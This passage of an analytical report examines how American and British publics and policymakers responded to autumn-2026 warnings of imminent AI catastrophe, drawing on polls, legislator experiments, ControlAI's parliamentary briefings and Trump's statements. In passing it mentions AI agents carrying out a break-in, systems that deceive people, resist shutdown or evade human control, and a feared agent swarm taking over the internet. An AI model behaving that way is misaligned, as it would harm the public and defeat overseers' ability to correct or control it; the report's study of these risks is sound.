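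This question also came closest of any in these polls to measuring how near the risk feels to people personally. The others asked how dangerous AI is to humanity or how fast it is developing, which people can answer without thinking about themselves. The warnings may have made Americans more worried about humanity without changing what they expect for their own lives. That would fit polls from before September, in which more people expected AI to harm employment than feared for their own jobs.

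Expectations about daily life may depend on things other than the warnings. A person who uses a chatbot for homework help and recipes could believe all of Amodei's essay and still expect more good than harm from AI on an ordinary day. So the unchanged figure counts against the idea that the warnings made AI feel personally threatening, but it is weak evidence of whether people believed them.

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was just as stable overall, but it had been high for months. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a May poll in which 71% held this view. The share was 65% in the Economist/YouGov poll that began on 29 May, and Fox News had found that six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. AP-NORC's 64% after the warnings falls in the middle of these results. Part of their 11-point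 spread comes from differences in wording and in who took part, since Fox News polled only registered voters.

Other concerns about AI were also rising before September. In Pew Research Center's June survey, adults under 30 had become more worried than older adults. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Comparing late September with one of those earlier years would therefore mistake a trend that began before the warnings for an effect of them.

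The warnings also began before September. Anthropic called in early June for companies to slow or suspend development, and in late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the government to help pace the development of AI that automates AI research. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model because of cybersecurity concerns. People who followed the news had therefore heard such warnings several times before Coxon resigned.

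If the summer's events had already worried the people who were easiest to worry, the September warnings could have had a smaller effect because fewer such people were left to reach. A poll from May would be a better baseline for the effect of all this news together, and a poll from the first week of September would be a better one for the effect of the essay. Researchers would need both to separate the essay's effect from that of the earlier news.

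### Worry rose more clearly than support for rules

In a Quinnipiac poll taken after the warnings, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 91% thought it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The AI Policy Institute and Verasight had already found similar majorities.

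Because so many people are already in favour, even a real increase in support would be small. Among liberals in YouGov's series, concern rose from 42% to 61%, a shift of about 0.48 SD if worry is normally distributed. If each SD of worry caused 0.2 SD more support for safety standards, liberals' support would rise by about 0.10 SD, from, say, 78% to 81%. A pollster would need about 2,800 liberals in each of two polls to detect that reliably, and most national polls have fewer respondents than that in total.

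Support for a stricter measure has more room to rise, so it is better for detecting an effect. When Quinnipiac offered people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The Quinnipiac poll suggests that, two weeks after insiders warned of disaster within months, fewer than a third of Americans preferred halting AI development to slowing it down. About twice as many people had backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey the year before, but they hadn't had to choose between stopping and slowing down, so the difference doesn't show that support collapsed.

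The people who gave the warnings also favored slowing AI development rather than stopping it. Altman said that pacing development did not mean stopping it. Americans may have adopted his view, or they may have preferred slowing down all along. A longstanding preference seems more likely, because a high share already thought in May that AI was moving too fast, and slowing down is the obvious remedy.

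Democrats and Republicans also differed less on policy goals than on the danger. Similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. A conservative who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still want humans to control AI. That agreement may matter more for a safety law than the 22-point gap between the parties on whether AI is developing too quickly.

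How people would act on their worries about AI is less clear. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Worried voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to choose a candidate based on the issue. This may be one reason AI ranked so low among voters' priorities in June.

### Whether it lasted

AP-NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, 16 days after Amodei's essay, while the story was still in the news. Its results could therefore reflect either a lasting change in opinion or brief alarm.

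In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked the increase in worry to that week's warnings. By late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people were especially concerned about privacy and trust. It also found that half of Britons were using AI every week, so worry had evidently not put them off it. Privacy and trust are everyday concerns, so people who name them first may have stopped thinking about rogue agents, or may never have thought about them.

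In spring 2023, prominent people also warned that AI might end humanity. The first poll in YouGov's American series came shortly after the open letter, when concern may have been temporarily high. Concern was three points lower by November and ten points lower by the end of 2024, even though AI had become much more capable. If concern follows the same course after September 2026, legislators who wait a year for public alarm to build will find that it has fallen.

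The decline may be slower this time. The 2023 warnings were about systems that nobody had built, while Amodei could cite an actual break-in by AI agents, and further incidents would remind people of it. But the 6 to 12 months he gave will have passed by September 2027, and if no swarm has taken over the internet by then, his critics can quote his essay against him.

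## What is known about policymakers

Even if all 535 members of Congress took part in a survey experiment comparing two messages, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.24 SD or more. Most of the messages tested on the public moved policy support by less than that. In practice few members would take part, because staff answer many enquiries on their behalf and a politician who admits to being frightened of AI, or to not understanding it, has to worry that the answer will get out.

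Researchers make do with small samples, officials far from national power, or what politicians do in public. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of how AI policy turns partisan, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states, fewer than 2% of the country's total.

Officials could come to feel that an AI catastrophe is near because they see the danger themselves, worried voters press them, or someone visits their office to explain it. There is less evidence about each of these routes than there is about the public, and much of it measures attention to AI in general rather than support for precautionary policy.

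### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on officials' own sense of risk comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and a new sample of 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, turning AI from a specialist subject into something officials could try themselves.

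| Officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, but it was a rise in agreement with a general statement. Support for particular measures, such as rules to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair, did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that support stayed the same, because each official saw only five of the 15 measures. Each measure therefore got only about 170 answers a year, and a ten-point shift could easily have gone undetected.

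It is harder to tell whether AI's dangers felt closer. Officials rated 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, from local jobs to war between great powers, and Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in any of them when they counted "don't know" answers as neutral. When they estimated the missing opinions instead, officials in 2023 expected significantly fewer benefits than those in 2022 and more harm beyond their own community, but not significantly more harm within it. The share expecting a bad overall effect by 2100 rose by 20 points (last two rows of the table), which also suggests that officials saw AI as more dangerous when support for regulation jumped. Officials probably did become more pessimistic about AI, most clearly about its effects on the country rather than on their own town.

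The survey had no control group, and public concern also rose that year while prominent researchers called for a pause. Officials may have been responding to ChatGPT, the warnings, their voters or other politicians.

Republican officials were slightly more pessimistic than Democratic officials about AI's effects on physical health and quality of life, but they gave less support to nearly every policy. Roniger found the same mismatch between worry and support for rules among ordinary Republicans. State legislators' responses to unusual weather split along party lines in much the same way.

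Policymakers can also feel that a danger is near but that dealing with it is someone else's job, which is a kind of institutional distance. Of the officials, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and only about a third thought it likely. More than half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. For most of them this distance was realistic, since the typical municipality in the sample had about 5,000 residents and its council will never license an AI model. It might have to vote on a data centre, though, which could put AI on its agenda without making catastrophe feel any nearer.

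In an appendix, Hatz and colleagues also report a small experiment on nearness itself. Before giving their view of AI's effects until 2100, some randomly chosen officials read "Think about children born in your community today," followed by a sentence pointing out that some of those children might still be alive in 2100. The two-sentence prompt resembles the letter to a future generation, and it links a distant date to people the official might meet.

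The prompt to think about local children had no significant effect on officials' attitudes to AI. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), officials who read it were 0.12 points more positive, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.27, which rules out all but a trivial shift towards pessimism. But the prompt contained no warning, and the researchers didn't measure how near AI's risks felt or test whether the prompt changed support for regulation. The 17 effects in the survey did not include extinction or loss of human control, so even the most pessimistic officials may not have had that kind of catastrophe in mind.

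### Do worried voters move legislators?

Politicians might act on an AI catastrophe that seems remote to them if it seems near to their voters. Researchers have studied whether politicians follow voters by checking whose public messages change first. *Bottom Up?*, a study of how state legislators choose which issues to discuss, draws on a collection of more than 122 million Twitter messages that state and national actors sent in 2018 and 2021. Legislators responded to both their constituents and national politicians, according to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University research centre that ran the study. Politically engaged partisans in their own state influenced them more than other constituents did.

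If the same holds for AI, average concern matters less than concern among the people who follow politics closely. By late September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, so Democratic legislators were probably hearing more about these risks from the constituents they listen to.

Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied a similar method to AI and federal policymakers. The public led policymakers' attention to AI in general, but it influenced how they talked about AI only when it discussed the economic side. Public discussion of ethics did not lead policymakers to discuss ethics more. This supports campaigners who want to start with jobs, but it leaves open whether the public would influence policymakers by talking about extinction, which is neither an economic subject nor quite what people mean by AI ethics.

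Both studies show who spoke first, which doesn't prove influence. A new product or a scandal can set voters talking a few days before senators, without any voter having persuaded a senator. Politicians can also discuss AI without passing laws on it. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, but only 14 became law. Hatz and colleagues describe many of these laws as aimed at single issues such as privacy or deepfakes in political advertising.

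Writing to politicians is a more direct form of pressure. British subscribers to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. The group estimates that these emails alone brought in five to ten new parliamentary supporters, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is at least 1,000 emails for each supporter. The emails may also have helped in other ways, such as making it easier for the group's staff to get meetings, but the estimate fits the low priority that voters give AI in polls.

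### An email to every state legislator

The largest experiment on politicians and AI tested how best to get their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They sent each legislator one of six messages at random. Every message invited the legislator to a webinar and contained either a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each also emphasised either ethics or competition over technology. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about growing rivalry with China.

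The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. According to the journal version, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, relative to the control email. If, hypothetically, 10 in 100 offices engaged with the control email, about 13 in 100 would have engaged with either of the others. Stories therefore did about as well as expert information, but not clearly better. On the same assumption, the difference between them would be 0.6 percentage points, and with a third of the offices receiving each kind of email, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2.7 points or more.

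The tie surprised Schiff and Schiff, because much of the effort to prepare legislators for AI consists of supplying expertise. It also suggests that making a harm feel nearer may not raise interest, since the story of a named man in a police cell is more concrete than a fact sheet, yet legislators' offices were about equally interested in both. In both parties, emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition. Engagement did differ by audience, and was higher among offices in well-resourced legislatures and in states with little previous experience of AI policy. People new to a subject also changed most in the As-If and Harvard studies.

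Clicks measure interest rather than agreement, since an office could open a story about wrongful arrest to prepare arguments against a ban on facial recognition. Some of the clicks were probably from staff. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, when invitations to AI webinars were still unusual for legislators. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk have no real victim like Robert Williams whose story they can tell, so the result is more encouraging for them about fact sheets than about stories.

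### Briefing British parliamentarians

The best-documented briefings on AI catastrophe were not randomly assigned. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes holding more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. Of the 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians in person and 14 were with staff only. ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

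Staff and MPs who saw an early version of the campaign's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. Extinction messages came last in some tests on the public, but those respondents were choosing between slogans, while the politicians were meeting someone who could answer their objections.

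Anyone can check the number of signatories, because signatures are public. The conversion rate, like almost everything else known about these meetings, comes from ControlAI itself. It covers only politicians who agreed to an hour on superintelligence, and they are more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation. There was no comparison group of parliamentarians who received a different briefing. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum is also by people with a stake in the answer, who disclose that they belong to a group ControlAI staff helped to found and that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on the draft.

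One comparison covers ControlAI's campaign and eight others. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI gained supporters at about twice that rate with some three advisers. The comparison slightly favours ControlAI because its statement asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which is easier to support than a new bill.

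García Martínez thinks it helps when the danger feels near. She writes that the threat can feel "somewhat distant" next to a constituency problem such as a poor bus service, and she thinks deepfakes and the visible pace of AI have made parliamentarians more receptive. This is a practitioner's impression, and she offers no measurements. She also reports that parliamentarians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. They found it easier to sign once colleagues they trusted had done so, and recruitment sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters. New information and the example of peers could explain most of the signatures even if the briefings did not make the danger feel nearer.

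One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation, as Witte's model implies she should with a frightened audience that has little confidence in the remedy. A crisis exercise, in which officials play their own roles in an invented emergency, might address the same complaint, because they would have to find out which powers they have and which they lack. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs, including some of ControlAI's supporters, tried to add a missing power by proposing an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

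The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave supporters more to say. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, complained about how far down the news she had to scroll to find the story. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, quotes her saying that such dangers should lead to "urgent action". But Berger was already leading the campaign, so the incident did not win her over. In the same interview, she asked for large investment in Britain's own AI industry as well as guardrails. A legislator worried about dependence on American and Chinese models can see urgency as a reason to develop AI at home as well as to restrict it.

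### From signatures to government policy

A stricter measure had less support in Parliament. On 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. More than 125 lawmakers had supported the earlier campaign, although they had far longer to sign. The letter and the bill it supported must have been in preparation before that week's warnings from AI insiders, because the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, the day Coxon spoke out, and the letter came a day before Amodei's essay.

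ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Private members' bills very rarely become law, and the government declined to support this one. In October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far any AI rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). So the warnings and two years of briefings had not settled the question for ministers.

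Access may be part of the reason. By lgonza's count from government disclosures, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings on AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, but its supporters are mostly backbenchers, who can speak and table amendments but cannot direct policy. The people in Westminster who feel the danger are therefore institutionally distant from those with the power to act, much as the American local officials were.

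Some messengers reach both the public and policymakers without claiming that catastrophe is close. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, a peer then cited this warning when asking the government what it was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The warning named no date or place, and it carried weight because of who gave it. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, also appealed to the interests of future people. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We owe it to future generations to act while we still can."

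### President Trump in autumn 2026

That autumn, Donald Trump received the most prominent warnings yet and responded to them publicly and repeatedly over ten weeks.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called the fear that AI would take over a "hoax" in a series of posts. He grouped it with the Russia investigation and climate change, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that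 AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

He went from calling the danger a hoax to saying it needs managing. His position on regulation changed much less, since he opposed binding rules in September and still opposed robust ones in November. In the climate trials, too, belief in the danger changed more easily than support for policy. His statements are poor evidence that he gradually came to feel the danger was real, because politicians choose what they say for an audience.

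Competition with China explains the part of Trump's position that did not change. In September he argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead, and in November he made any guardrails conditional on keeping up. Putting a task force under the head of national intelligence also fits his view of AI as mainly a matter of national security. Basu lists other reasons for his enthusiasm, including the data centre boom, the stock market and the technology executives competing for his attention. None of these reasons depends on whether a catastrophe is near, and all of them predate the warnings, so they explain his resistance better than they explain his softer tone.

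The midterm elections of 3 November could explain the softer tone. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and a president can announce a task force without giving up much. The firmest statement against regulation came after the vote, which fits this explanation. However, a president who was simply following voters would hardly have begun with "hoax" seven weeks before polling day. Trump's adviser David Sacks and the co-hosts of Sacks's podcast also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation timed for the campaign, and Trump accused Democrats of stoking it. On that view, conceding anything in September would have helped his opponents. The November statement also had a different audience, foreign leaders, so it was partly a way of refusing international rules.

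Distrust of the messengers also mattered. Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. A warning is easy to dismiss, however imminent the danger, when the speaker seems to have no honest motive for giving it.

Other politicians heard the same warnings and drew different conclusions. Common Dreams reported that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and a testing regime were in place. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal with the concern in Europe and China. The date in Amodei's essay was the same for all of them, but they differed in their party, their allies and what they stood to lose from a slowdown. One president and four statements are too little evidence to tell how much each of these differences mattered.
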